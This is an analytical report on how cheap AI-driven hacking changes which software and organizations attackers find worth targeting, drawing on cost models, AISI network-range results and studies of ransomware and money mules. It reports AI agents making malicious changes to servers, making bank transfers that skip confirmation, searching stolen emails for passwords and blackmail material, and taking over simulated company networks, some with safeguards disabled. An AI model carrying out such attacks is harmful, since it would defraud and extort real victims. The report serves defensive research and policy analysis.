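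The 2025 paper on browser extensions includes a few small tests of tasks that an attacker would have to repeat for each victim. In one, an AI agent controlling five test web servers, each running different software, received a single instruction to make the same malicious change on all of them. It succeeded on all five on the first try, although one server failed to restart. A criminal without AI would have needed a separate program for each server. In another, an agent entered a $500 transfer in a logged-in session on a bank's website for about $3 in fees, although the bank would normally have asked for a second confirmation.

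The researchers also used AI models to search half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, for passwords and card numbers. The cheapest models did this for $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. They found about twice as many passwords and raised far fewer false alarms than an ordinary search tool, which cost $1.50 for the whole archive. A deeper search for blackmail material needed a stronger model and cost several thousand dollars, roughly $20 or more per employee.

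These amounts are far below the $60 per victim that made every attack unprofitable in the earlier example. But they cover single tasks that start after the break-in, on systems where nobody was trying to stop the agent.

Simulated networks come closer to testing a whole attack. AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. The exercise begins after the attacker has gained access. A long run by Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the attack, and V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker Claude model released seven months earlier, so it is worse value than its price suggests.

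Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this network, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, by routes AISI had not planned. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test, so customers using the public versions might not get the same result.

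It is still unclear how well an attack that works on one victim will work on the next. Some evidence favors attackers. In the first smart-contract study, Opus 4.5 earned $3.5 million from a flaw that brought GPT-5 $1.12 million, mostly because it also attacked other contracts with the same mistake. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while published exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. That reliability matters to an attacker who may get only one try. But the networks of 10,000 small firms that use the same product vary more than copies of a smart contract, which are nearly identical.

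None of these studies ran one attack against many networks with different layouts, so the per-target cost is the least measured of the three. AISI's figures give the price of a run, but the cost per victim also depends on how often runs succeed. At $85 a run, each victim costs an attacker $170 on average if half the runs succeed and $8,500 if one in a hundred does.

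## Which software and organizations become newly exposed

Fixed cost has protected software with few users, and per-target cost has protected organizations with little to steal. Some organizations depend on both. A small clinic, for example, might use a specialist booking program behind an old router and have nobody on staff responsible for security.

### Programs with few users

WordPress, a free system for managing websites, runs more than 42% of all sites. Its users extend it with plugins, small programs that add features such as contact forms or online shops. Anyone can publish a plugin in the official store, so quality varies. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that WPScan, a database of WordPress flaws, lists more than 70,000 known flaws. The most popular plugins have over 10 million installations, but many have very few.

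Small plugins lose their protection more completely than most software. Their code is public, so a model can read it. The same exploit usually works on every site that has the plugin, so the cost per target is close to zero. At the prices worked out earlier, an exploit could pay for itself on little more than a thousand sites. Attackers were already using flaws in small plugins in early 2026, so AI mostly adds to an existing exposure. Small sites still have some protection because each may be worth much less than the assumed 50 cents, and a hosting company may block an attack for all its customers at once.

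When a company writes software for its own use, an attacker has only one victim to spread the fixed cost over, so it is effectively a per-target cost. If understanding the program takes $50,000 of skilled work, the attacker has to get more than $50,000 out of that company. If it takes $1,000, companies that would yield a few thousand dollars become targets. The attacker also can't get a copy to practice on, so they have to send requests to the live program, where the owner may notice them.

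AI agents can already find flaws in companies' systems from outside. XBOW, a commercial agent, submits reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to test their systems. By June 2025, companies had judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports genuine, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But these companies had invited the testing, so XBOW did not need to avoid detection.

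Owners of in-house software may find it harder to benefit from AI. Murphy and Stone noted in 2025 that models struggled much more with reworking old code than with writing new code. They also pointed out that each company has to fit new defensive tools to its own systems, because every company's systems are different. The same differences slow attackers down. Murphy and Stone thought an outside supplier with mediocre security might still be safer than an internal program that isn't kept up to date. Nobody knows how much in-house software exists or how quickly its owners fix it, because public catalogues of flaws rarely cover programs that only one company uses.

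### Components with one maintainer

Developers build programs from free, ready-made components, and a single neglected component can end up inside thousands of products whose users never chose it. Open Source Security (2025), a blog, examined npm, the main collection of JavaScript components. About half of the 13,000 components with more than a million downloads a month had only one maintainer, as did more than four million projects across npm.

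This code used to be protected because it was dull and took effort to understand. Murphy and Stone argue that an attacker willing to spend enough on AI could now understand many small components better than their maintainers do. Developers usually test each component separately, so a flaw may appear only when two components make different assumptions about the same data. A model could trace such combinations across a whole product. The source code is public, and so are many fixes in progress, which attackers can read before users receive an update.

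Maintainers often lack the money to run the same searches themselves. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* describes them doing security work on nights and weekends while outsiders with bigger budgets send them more and more reports to check. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outside finders reported in bulk, though some of these reporting programs predated AI models. Even an unfixed flaw in a component is useless to an attacker if the finished product never passes outside data to the faulty part.

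After a component is fixed, the products that contain it must also be updated. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers and had a simple fix. But many products with a web interface contained a copy of the library, so their makers had to rebuild and test them before customers could get the fix. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that it never happened where the maker had gone out of business.

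### Programs without public source code

Sellers of closed-source software deliver only the compiled version, which is slow and difficult for people to study. This added to the upfront work of developing an attack, especially for specialist business programs with few customers. Mythos Preview built exploits for Windows, which is closed source, and this suggests that the barrier is now much lower. Even in 2025, Murphy and Stone treated keeping source code secret as only a partial defense, because state-backed hackers had sometimes broken into companies' private code repositories.

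The maker of a closed program still has one advantage, because it can search the readable source code while attackers have to work from the compiled version. In the first ten months of 2026, vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software as a year earlier, while third parties such as researchers published 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

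Only makers that search get this advantage, and customers don't always push them to. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT that it had bought a new customer-management program that didn't support two-factor authentication, even though the interviewee had raised this before the purchase.

### Devices and machines that nobody updates

Criminals have long used automatic tools to hijack household routers and cameras in bulk, but those tools worked on common models. A model with few owners was rarely worth studying, since each device brought in little money. AI reduces the one-time work of studying a model's built-in software, though each device is still worth little. Once the maker stops supporting a device, the device will normally never receive another fix.

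That makes an abandoned device more attractive than it looks. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, the most an attacker will pay for a new exploit is proportional to

δ/(λ + δ)

where λ is again the speed of patching and δ the attacker's impatience. If λ and δ are equal, the fraction is one half. If no patch exists, λ is zero and the fraction is 1, so the attacker can justify spending twice as much.

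As Manheim noted, a cheap device may also give attackers a way to reach more valuable targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns that important systems often rely on barely maintained embedded computers (small computers built into other equipment), and that attackers could enter through these with less chance of being noticed, then move to more sensitive parts of a network. This is a forecast, and moving through the network would take effort for each target.

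Industrial and medical equipment can stay in use for decades, so replacing its software may be slow and risky. One large manufacturer told DSIT that "our machines rely on old software", which kept it from meeting the Cyber Essentials standard. Attackers have had little reason to learn how a production line or a hospital scanner works when they could demand a ransom by locking office computers. AI makes this unfamiliar software easier to study, but a criminal still needs a way to reach the machine and to profit from controlling it.

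Old machines can be infected even when nobody targets them. In 2017 the WannaCry program spread by itself between Windows computers and locked their files for ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. The attack severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day and caused over $4 billion in losses worldwide, yet the attackers received only about $250,000, according to Murphy and Stone. An attacker's profit is therefore a poor measure of the harm. A self-spreading attack that costs $10,000 to build can be worthwhile even if the attackers collect only a tiny fraction of what their victims lose.

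### Organizations on the trailing edge

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy of Harvard Law School and independent researcher Twm Stone, classifies organizations by whether they take the risk of attack seriously and whether they can do much about it. The largest technology companies meet both criteria, and Murphy and Stone call them "leading-edge". They think a large share of companies fail one or both, and they call these trailing-edge.

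Their figures for Britain came from the government survey published in 2025. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. The 2026 edition from DSIT updates all three:

| Share of UK organizations with | All businesses, 2025 | All businesses, 2026 | Medium businesses, 2026 | Large businesses, 2026 | Charities, 2026 |
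|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy of updating within 14 days | 32% | 34% | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| Two-factor authentication | 40% | 47% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| Staff training or awareness activities | 19% | 19% | 54% | 84% | 17% |

Two-factor authentication is spreading, but the other two measures have barely changed. An update policy also doesn't guarantee that updates get installed. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, and an earlier study in which a patch took more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

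Murphy and Stone argue that spending so little was reasonable while attacks were rare. Companies tend to raise their security budgets sharply after a successful attack, which suggests that managers had expected either no attack or little damage. Murphy and Stone call this "not, on the whole, an incorrect assumption for the world today". Attacks needed skilled people at many stages, but well-paid software jobs drew such people away from crime, and the risk of arrest deterred some of the rest.

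Suppose that good security would cost a firm £5,000 a year and would prevent a breach costing £50,000. If the firm bears the whole loss, the security is worth buying only when the yearly chance of a breach is above 10%. At 1%, the firm expects to lose £500 a year without it and should save the money. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss is £10,000 and the firm should buy the security, even though its own systems haven't changed. But a breach also harms customers, because criminals can use their leaked details. If £30,000 of the £50,000 loss falls on customers, the firm counts only its own £20,000, and the security isn't worth buying for the firm until the chance passes 25%. Between 10% and 25%, the firm saves money on average by going without, but it and its customers together lose more than the security would have cost.

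According to Murphy and Stone, AI raises the chance of attack because attackers can leave more of the work to a model, people without much skill can attempt attacks, and culprits are harder to identify by their habits and reused tools. AI also shortens the time between the release of a fix and the first exploit based on it, so a company that catches up with today's best practice may still patch too slowly.

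They therefore think that the usual debate over the offense-defense balance overlooks these organizations. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that extra investment on both sides favors attackers while spending is low and defenders once it is high, because a system has a finite number of flaws and a defender who spends enough can plausibly find all of them. That result helps only a defender who keeps spending, which trailing-edge organizations don't do.

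Murphy and Stone's main example, the credit agency Equifax, was a large company with its own security staff. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free component for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax started patching at once but missed an application in an old part of its network. Attackers got in two months later, stayed for 76 days and took the records of about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how Equifax handled patches, but the company had not carried out the audit's recommendations. So even a well-known, well-staffed company can run forgotten systems that are as exposed as a small firm's. Irregular expects cheaper attacks to let intruders examine more of a large company's systems, which would make them more likely to find the forgotten ones.

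Murphy and Stone concede that a breach may cost a firm less than preventing it, but a firm has two reasons not to wait until attackers notice it. Security staff are already scarce, and if many firms are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few people. Repairs also take a long time. Equifax had been trying to modernize its security for two years before its breach without achieving several of its main goals, so a firm that starts after its first attack could be vulnerable for years. A firm whose losses fall mostly on other people lacks these incentives to start early, which is why Murphy and Stone also want governments to step in.

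Their forecast depends on criminals getting capable models without effective safeguards, and open-weight models have since made that much more plausible. But the surge they predicted had not reached British firms by the end of 2025. DSIT's survey found that the share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. The interviews predate Mythos Preview, so the survey doesn't measure the effect of newer models.

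Small firms are the clearest case of targets protected by the work each attack takes, since criminals already have exploits for the common products they use. Among micro businesses, 44% use an outside cybersecurity provider, and cloud services also help because the supplier installs the updates. Schools and local governments are probably in a similar position, with tight budgets and few specialists, but there is less evidence. DSIT reports on schools in a separate annex and doesn't survey local governments. Charities, which also tend to have little money for security, do worse than businesses on all three measures in the table.

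| Group | What kept attackers away | Cost that AI lowers | What still protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plugins and applications | Too few users to repay an exploit | Fixed | Low value per user, blocking by hosting companies |
| In-house software | A single victim, unfamiliar code, no copy to study | Fixed, all of it spent on one victim | Attackers have to probe the live system |
| Open-source components with one or two maintainers | Dull code that few experts studied | Fixed | The flaw may be out of reach in the finished product |
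| Closed-source programs | Compiled code that is slow to study | Fixed | The maker can search the source code |
| Devices past support | Low value, many rare models | Fixed | Low value, unless the device leads to something richer |
| Industrial and medical equipment | Unfamiliar systems, easier ways to demand a ransom | Mostly fixed | Limited access, difficulty of making money from it |
| Small firms, schools, local governments | Little to steal | Per-target | Work after the break-in, outside providers, cloud services |

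### Whether neglected code really has more flaws

Most of the table depends on a prediction by Carlini and colleagues that code nobody has studied contains many easy flaws. If they are right, AI should find far fewer flaws in software that experts have examined for years.

The data-transfer program curl seems to fit this pattern. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) that its developers have written and rewritten each line about four times on average. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos Preview scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably to the disclosure of a dozen or more security flaws. Stenberg thinks new flaws in curl are slowly becoming harder to find, and that any project never searched with AI probably contains huge numbers of flaws.

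Even in curl, people searching with AI keep finding flaws, but rarely ones that an attacker would want. By late May 2026, weeks after that scan, Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) counted twelve confirmed flaws awaiting publication, a record for the project. Researchers were sending more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. The most recent severe flaw dated from October 2023, and all those found since were of low or medium severity.

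AI has found far more flaws in other well-studied software, despite decades of human review. The startup AISLE's system found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL's developers announced in January 2026, and 13 of the 14 that received a 2025 identifier, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. Lbath and colleagues found that researchers reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in mid-to-late 2026 as in 2025. Lbath's team could date most flaws in the core of Linux but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the finding mainly concerns software that many people had already examined.

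Evidence about less-studied software is thinner. AISLE used the same analyzer on OpenEMR, an open-source medical records program, and found 38 flaws in the first quarter of 2026, more than half of the security flaws the project announced in that period. Some could have let attackers steal or change patient information, according to SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*. The developers have since fixed them. More than 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, but experts have probably examined it much less than OpenSSL.

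The number of flaws found in a program depends partly on its size, how long somebody searched and what they classed as a flaw, so the counts don't show that OpenEMR had three times as many flaws as OpenSSL. Very obscure programs can even look safer on this measure because they are so small. Most of the browser extensions that Carlini and colleagues searched had no confirmed flaw.

A fairer comparison would use one tool on both kinds of software. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) comes fairly close. It used an AI system to write test programs for a predetermined list of projects, some run by partners and others chosen at random. The system produced 2.0 flaw reports per partner project and 1.6 per random one. That is no sign of a large difference, but the study grouped projects by partnership, not by how much anyone had examined them. The maintainers'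 responses differed more. Partners had fixed or confirmed 22 of 24 reports, while the random projects had dealt with only 7 of 18 and had not yet answered the other 11.

The kind of code may matter as much as how often people have checked it. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the frontier could rediscover real flaws that AI had found before. They generally could in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, but had more trouble with large infrastructure programs written in C. WordPress plugins and many small business applications use JavaScript and PHP, so they would be easier to search even if experts had studied them. *HoF-Bench* also ran each search four times, and in 62% of the cases in which a model found a flaw, it did so in only some of the runs. A single clean scan, like the one of curl, is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

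The largest search so far doesn't settle the question either. By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which estimated that they contained 23,019 flaws, an average of up to 23 per project. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the most serious ones and confirmed 90.6%. These totals don't separate well-studied projects from neglected ones. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public record about five months after Glasswing began and found 202 fixed flaws across 113 projects, an average of fewer than two each. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The number of fixed flaws is low mostly because people are slow to check and repair them, so it is a poor measure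 of how many exist.

An attacker needs only one good flaw, so the cost of finding the first one matters more than the total. By that measure, neglected software looks easier to attack. Finding a high-severity flaw in the browser extensions cost less than a hundredth as much in model fees as the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw, even with a much weaker model. The comparison is rough, because a severe flaw in a small extension gives an attacker much less than one in an operating system.

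If AI keeps finding plenty of flaws in well-studied software, attackers could even shift away from the long tail, since each of those flaws exposes far more victims. But the makers of well-studied software also find those flaws and can fix them. Lbath and colleagues note that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code than they had before. By contrast, a flaw in a plugin whose developer doesn't answer emails may stay unfixed for as long as anyone uses the plugin.

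## What still limits attackers when break-ins are cheap

A criminal who breaks into a neglected plugin or a small firm's server hasn't earned anything yet. Someone still has to find something worth taking, turn it into money, hide where the money went and avoid prison. Making flaws easier to find and exploit doesn't make any of these steps easier, which is the best reason to doubt that AI will soon expose the whole long tail of neglected targets.

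### How much a free break-in saves

Suppose an extortion operation costs $100,000, of which the break-in accounts for $30,000. If AI makes the break-in free, each operation costs $70,000, and a gang with a fixed budget can run 100/70, or 1.43, times as many. However good AI gets at breaking in, it can't raise that number any further. If AI removes a share s of the cost, the number of operations per dollar rises by a factor of

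1/(1 − s)

| Share of the cost that AI removes | Operations per dollar, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The lower cost also makes more firms worth attacking. A firm that would bring in $80,000 isn't worth attacking when an operation costs $100,000, but it is at $70,000. If thousands of firms would bring in between $70,000 and $100,000, the number of profitable targets could grow by much more than 43%, and new gangs may form to attack them. Most of the long tail would bring in less than $70,000 and is still not worth attacking.

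### Why thieves can't use most stolen passwords

Password theft is the best-studied crime in which breaking in is easier than getting the money out. Florêncio and Herley explain why the money is hard to get out in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010). In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could send their savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks could not survive that, so such transfers must be hard to make.

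Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, often believing this is a work-from-home job. In a typical case, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by a service that can't reverse payments. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has then lost nothing, and the mule owes the $8,100 that the thief has in effect stolen from them.

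Attackers need money mules to turn stolen bank logins into cash, and mules are scarce. Florêncio and Herley's *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011) cites an estimate by the network company Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. One network of infected computers was collecting about 300,000 bank passwords a year, so using them all would have taken roughly 300,000 mules a year.

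At Cisco's ratio, criminals could lose 99% of their stolen passwords and still have 100 for every mule. An AI system that doubled the supply of passwords would not add any thefts. Prices at the time fit this explanation. Sellers asked for at most about 5% of an account's balance, leaving the rest for whoever could empty it. These were only asking prices, though, and nobody had published an observed sale.

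The difficulty of getting money out also affected which companies criminals targeted. The four US financial firms that managed the most money received less than 1% of phishing attacks in 2007, while 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal. One of the four, Fidelity, held about 100 times as much money as PayPal handled in a year, and its customers logged in with only a username and password. But people use PayPal to pay strangers and Fidelity to save. Florêncio and Herley conclude that criminals chose the account that was easier to empty, even though PayPal offered stronger login protection.

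This protection is weaker for businesses, because Regulation E covers only consumers. Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen bank logins were small and medium-sized firms rather than mules, according to the blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* by jabenninghoff (2012). Florêncio and Herley accept that small firms make better targets. They list five thefts from organizations in which criminals took about $5 million in total and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. They roughly estimate that thieves could steal $125 million a year in total, if they took $10,000 from each of 1% of the 1.25 million US firms with 10 to 1,000 employees.

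### Persuading the victim to pay

Ransomware gangs don't need a mule because the victim sends the money deliberately, usually in a cryptocurrency, but they do depend on the victim's willingness to pay. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the costs and success rates of such attacks without AI. In one of its nine scenarios, gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees.

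They estimated that 6.4% of attacks succeed technically, and assumed that 30% of the firms breached then pay an average of $550,000. Average revenue is therefore $165,000 per successful attack, or about $10,600 per attempt. At 200 attempts a year, the gang takes in $2.1 million, which leaves each member roughly $150,000 after costs, including a fee of about 20% to the criminals who supply the ransomware.

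In this estimate, the gang gets in 60% of the time, and most failures come after that. If AI made entry certain, the overall success rate would rise from 6.4% to 10.7%, a factor of 1.67. The gang would earn more, but about 89% of its attacks would still fail.

The cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues consulted also doubted that AI could do much to make victims pay. Whether a firm pays depends on its finances, backups, insurance and rules about paying. Gangs already fit their demands to the size of the firm, because a larger demand may put it out of business. Some experts thought AI could still help criminals who write poor English, or find more damaging material to threaten a firm with. Others pointed out that the police have professional negotiators who would do far better than an AI.

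### What AI can do after the break-in

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, by Carlini and colleagues, disputes the assumption that the work after a break-in stays expensive. Locking files for ransom fails against victims who have backups or keep everything in the cloud, but a language model can search each victim's data for something they would pay to protect.

Their measurements support this for some kinds of data. In their test on the Enron emails, the model was worth its extra cost over an ordinary search tool if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents. The model also worked almost equally well in ten other languages, while the ordinary tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English. Photographs looked much less profitable. Searching a million images from the public web cost about a cent per image and found 12 with sensitive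 financial information, or roughly $830 per useful image, though a victim's own computer would probably contain a higher share.

Finding more bank passwords doesn't help a thief who has too few mules to empty the accounts he already has. Finding a secret he can use for blackmail does help, because the victim pays him directly. AI is therefore likely to increase extortion more than theft from bank accounts.

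A stronger argument is that automated work after the break-in is more dangerous than new flaws. Large software makers have dealt with newly found flaws for more than twenty years, and for a while they can search their own code and release fixes faster. But no patch exists for an intruder who uses one person's legitimate access and the trust of colleagues to reach others. Automating this later work would raise AI's savings in the table above from 30% of the cost to 60% or 90%. AISI's results give the argument some support, since Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network once it was inside. But that network had no active defenders, and AISI said that completing the test doesn't show that a model could attack well-defended systems. Nobody has published a comparable test of an AI system that negotiates a ransom with a victim or moves the money afterwards.

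### Police, partners and rivals

The defender advantages listed in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) include that attacks take time and that attackers are illegitimate. Criminals can't enforce a contract, advertise for staff or complain when a partner cheats them. For this reason, some experts in the study by Murray and colleagues thought the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation was trust rather than skill. LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims also need a reason to believe a gang will keep its word, which an unknown newcomer can't offer.

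More attacks also mean more chances of being caught. If each attack carried a 0.1% risk of arrest, a gang that made 200 attacks a year would have an 18% chance of arrest that year, and one that used AI to make 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The same problem applies to splitting a large theft into many small ones. Florêncio and Herley calculate that to have an even chance of getting away with a thousand small transfers, a thief must keep the risk that anyone notices a given transfer below 0.07%.

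How much protection this gives depends on whether anyone pursues the criminals. In 2011, Florêncio and Herley described prosecution as extremely rare, and gangs in countries that tolerate them can attack foreign victims at little risk. Police can still damage a gang. They disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and payouts to its members fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025.

Criminals also compete with one another. Anyone can take up password theft and copy whatever works, so new thieves keep arriving until the crime pays no better than other opportunities. The pool of money also shrinks as banks tighten their checks and users become more suspicious. Ransomware attackers face a similar problem. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024, and Murray and colleagues assume that about 3,000 people carry out the attacks, an average of about $270,000 each before costs. If AI tripled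 the number of attackers without adding victims who pay, the average would fall to about $90,000.

Competition limits what criminals earn, but it does little to protect the long tail of smaller targets. As well-known targets become crowded, a gang can earn more from a small firm that nobody else has tried than from a large one that three rivals are already attacking. Latecomers have the strongest reason to look for targets that others haven't tried.

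### The price of computing

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that computing costs will favor attackers. It says older automated security tools needed little computing power, but the strongest AI systems need more and more, so defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they own. Suppose a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per system. A company would have to spend $1 million to check 1,000 systems, while an attacker can search ten for $10,000 and needs only one of them to be weak. CNAS adds that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI, because mistakes hurt them less than they hurt defenders.

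Expensive computing protects neglected systems, though, because attackers who have to choose will pick the valuable ones, just as skilled people did. A long run on AISI's smaller practice network cost $85, which is less than 1% of the estimated $10,600 that a ransomware attempt on a medium-sized firm brings in on average. But if a firm would pay only $5,000, and the chances of success and payment stayed the same, an attempt would bring in $96 on average, and the computing would use up nearly all of it.

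At that price, the cost of computing alone is almost enough to protect a firm with $5,000 to lose. This protection weakens as prices fall, and open-weight models already cost less per run. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker loses little when a model makes mistakes, since a 10% failure rate lowers the value of a campaign by only 10%.

### Estimates of how many more attacks to expect

Murray and colleagues also tried to quantify what AI adds. For each scenario they estimated the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts made estimates for ransomware against smaller firms, then revised them after discussing them in an online workshop. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds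 of specialist and had one human expert check the results.

The experts estimated how each number would change if AI could solve security exercises of a given difficulty, taken from two published tests. Murray and colleagues then ran a simulation that drew at random from these estimates many thousands of times, to show how uncertain the totals were. They compared a world without AI with two levels of AI ability, that of the best models in October 2025 and that of a model able to solve every exercise. The simulated experts gave these figures for the ransomware scenario, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets. The last row is the product of the most likely values and is only a rough guide.

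| Ransomware against smaller firms | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Attacks per year | 2,000 | About 2,600 | About 4,400 |

Most of the growth comes from new gangs rather than existing gangs attacking more often. The number of attacks per attacker was not the main reason for a rise in harm in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of detection and the lack of infrastructure. The number of attacks grew most in two scenarios that need little skill, phishing by amateurs and data theft with purchased passwords.

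The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. In some comparisons, the human experts expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large. The human experts disagreed with one another most about quantities. If the human experts are closer to the truth, a doubling of attacks is an underestimate.

Murray and colleagues then asked whether AI would bring larger and better defended targets within reach. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The number of gangs attacking large companies hardly rose, and successful attacks on those companies increased only modestly, while both grew much more for smaller firms. Results for electricity companies were mixed. More attackers turned to large utilities, especially at the higher level of ability, but successful attacks on large utilities grew less than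 those on small ones.

These results support the idea that cheap AI first adds victims among weaker targets. But the smaller firms in the scenario still have at least 75 employees, so the study provides little evidence about a shop with five. It also leaves out defenders' responses and assumes that criminals can use the models without restriction. Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the last column is probably the better guide to late 2026.

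### Attackers who don't need a profit

All of these limits apply to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues point out that curiosity and ideology drove many early attacks, such as the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website, and that other attackers aim to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or serve a government. Such attackers have no ransom to negotiate or money to launder. If a saboteur spends $30,000 on the break-in and $5,000 on the damage, a free break-in would let them run seven times as many operations on the same budget, compared with 1.43 times as many for the extortionist.

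Florêncio and Herley welcomed the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for money, which many others saw as a dangerous escalation, because banks have had centuries of practice against fraud and robbing them is much harder than "simply smashing things up". The same number of hackers would probably do more harm if they weren't trying to make money.

Governments have other limits. CNAS notes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, contrary to many forecasts, and attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of labor that a sophisticated attack takes. AI could remove that limit, but governments would still fear retaliation. In their electricity scenarios, for example, Murray and colleagues assume a state that wants to cause blackouts without provoking a full-scale response. In the ChinaTalk interview *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua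 Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never came, and whether swarms of AI agents could change that.

Spies are less likely to hold back. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, reports in *Scaling Intelligence* that the security company CrowdStrike saw 38% more intrusions linked to China in 2025, and calls this pace impractical without AI. This is weak evidence that AI caused the rise, because more staff or better detection could also explain it. Carlini and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to add little for governments, because governments already have all the skilled people they need. That reasoning is more convincing for a state's most important targets than for the thousands of minor officials, local agencies and small suppliers it would like to watch but has never had the staff to pursue.

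### Low-value targets and large harm

Some attackers want a weak system because of what it connects to. In the Cloud Hopper campaign, a hacking group broke into companies that manage other companies' computers and gained access to many of their clients' networks. Suppose a small supplier has only $500 worth stealing and costs $1,000 to attack. A 1% chance that it leads to a customer worth $100,000 to the attacker raises its average value to $1,500, which makes it a target. The attacker can also sell the access instead of making the second break-in, as criminals known as initial access brokers do with networks they have no use for themselves. One expert in the study by Murray and colleagues said that eight brokers account for 80% of the access for sale, so this trade still depends on a few people.

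Hacked devices can also be valuable to attackers only in bulk. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers, and its users flooded chosen websites with traffic from them until the sites went down. One such attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other services hard to reach for much of a day. At the price Herley cited for infected computers, 10 to 18 cents each, 100,000 of them would cost $10,000 to $18,000. The owners of the cameras had little reason to notice, because the attacks harmed other people.

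Even criminals who want money can cause far more damage than they earn, as WannaCry did. In the ransomware scenario, the average victim loses $650,000 in recovery costs and lost business, on top of an average of $165,000 in ransom. Together, victims lose about $5 for each dollar the gang receives. The 70% of firms that refuse to pay deprive the gang of income but still have to repair their systems.

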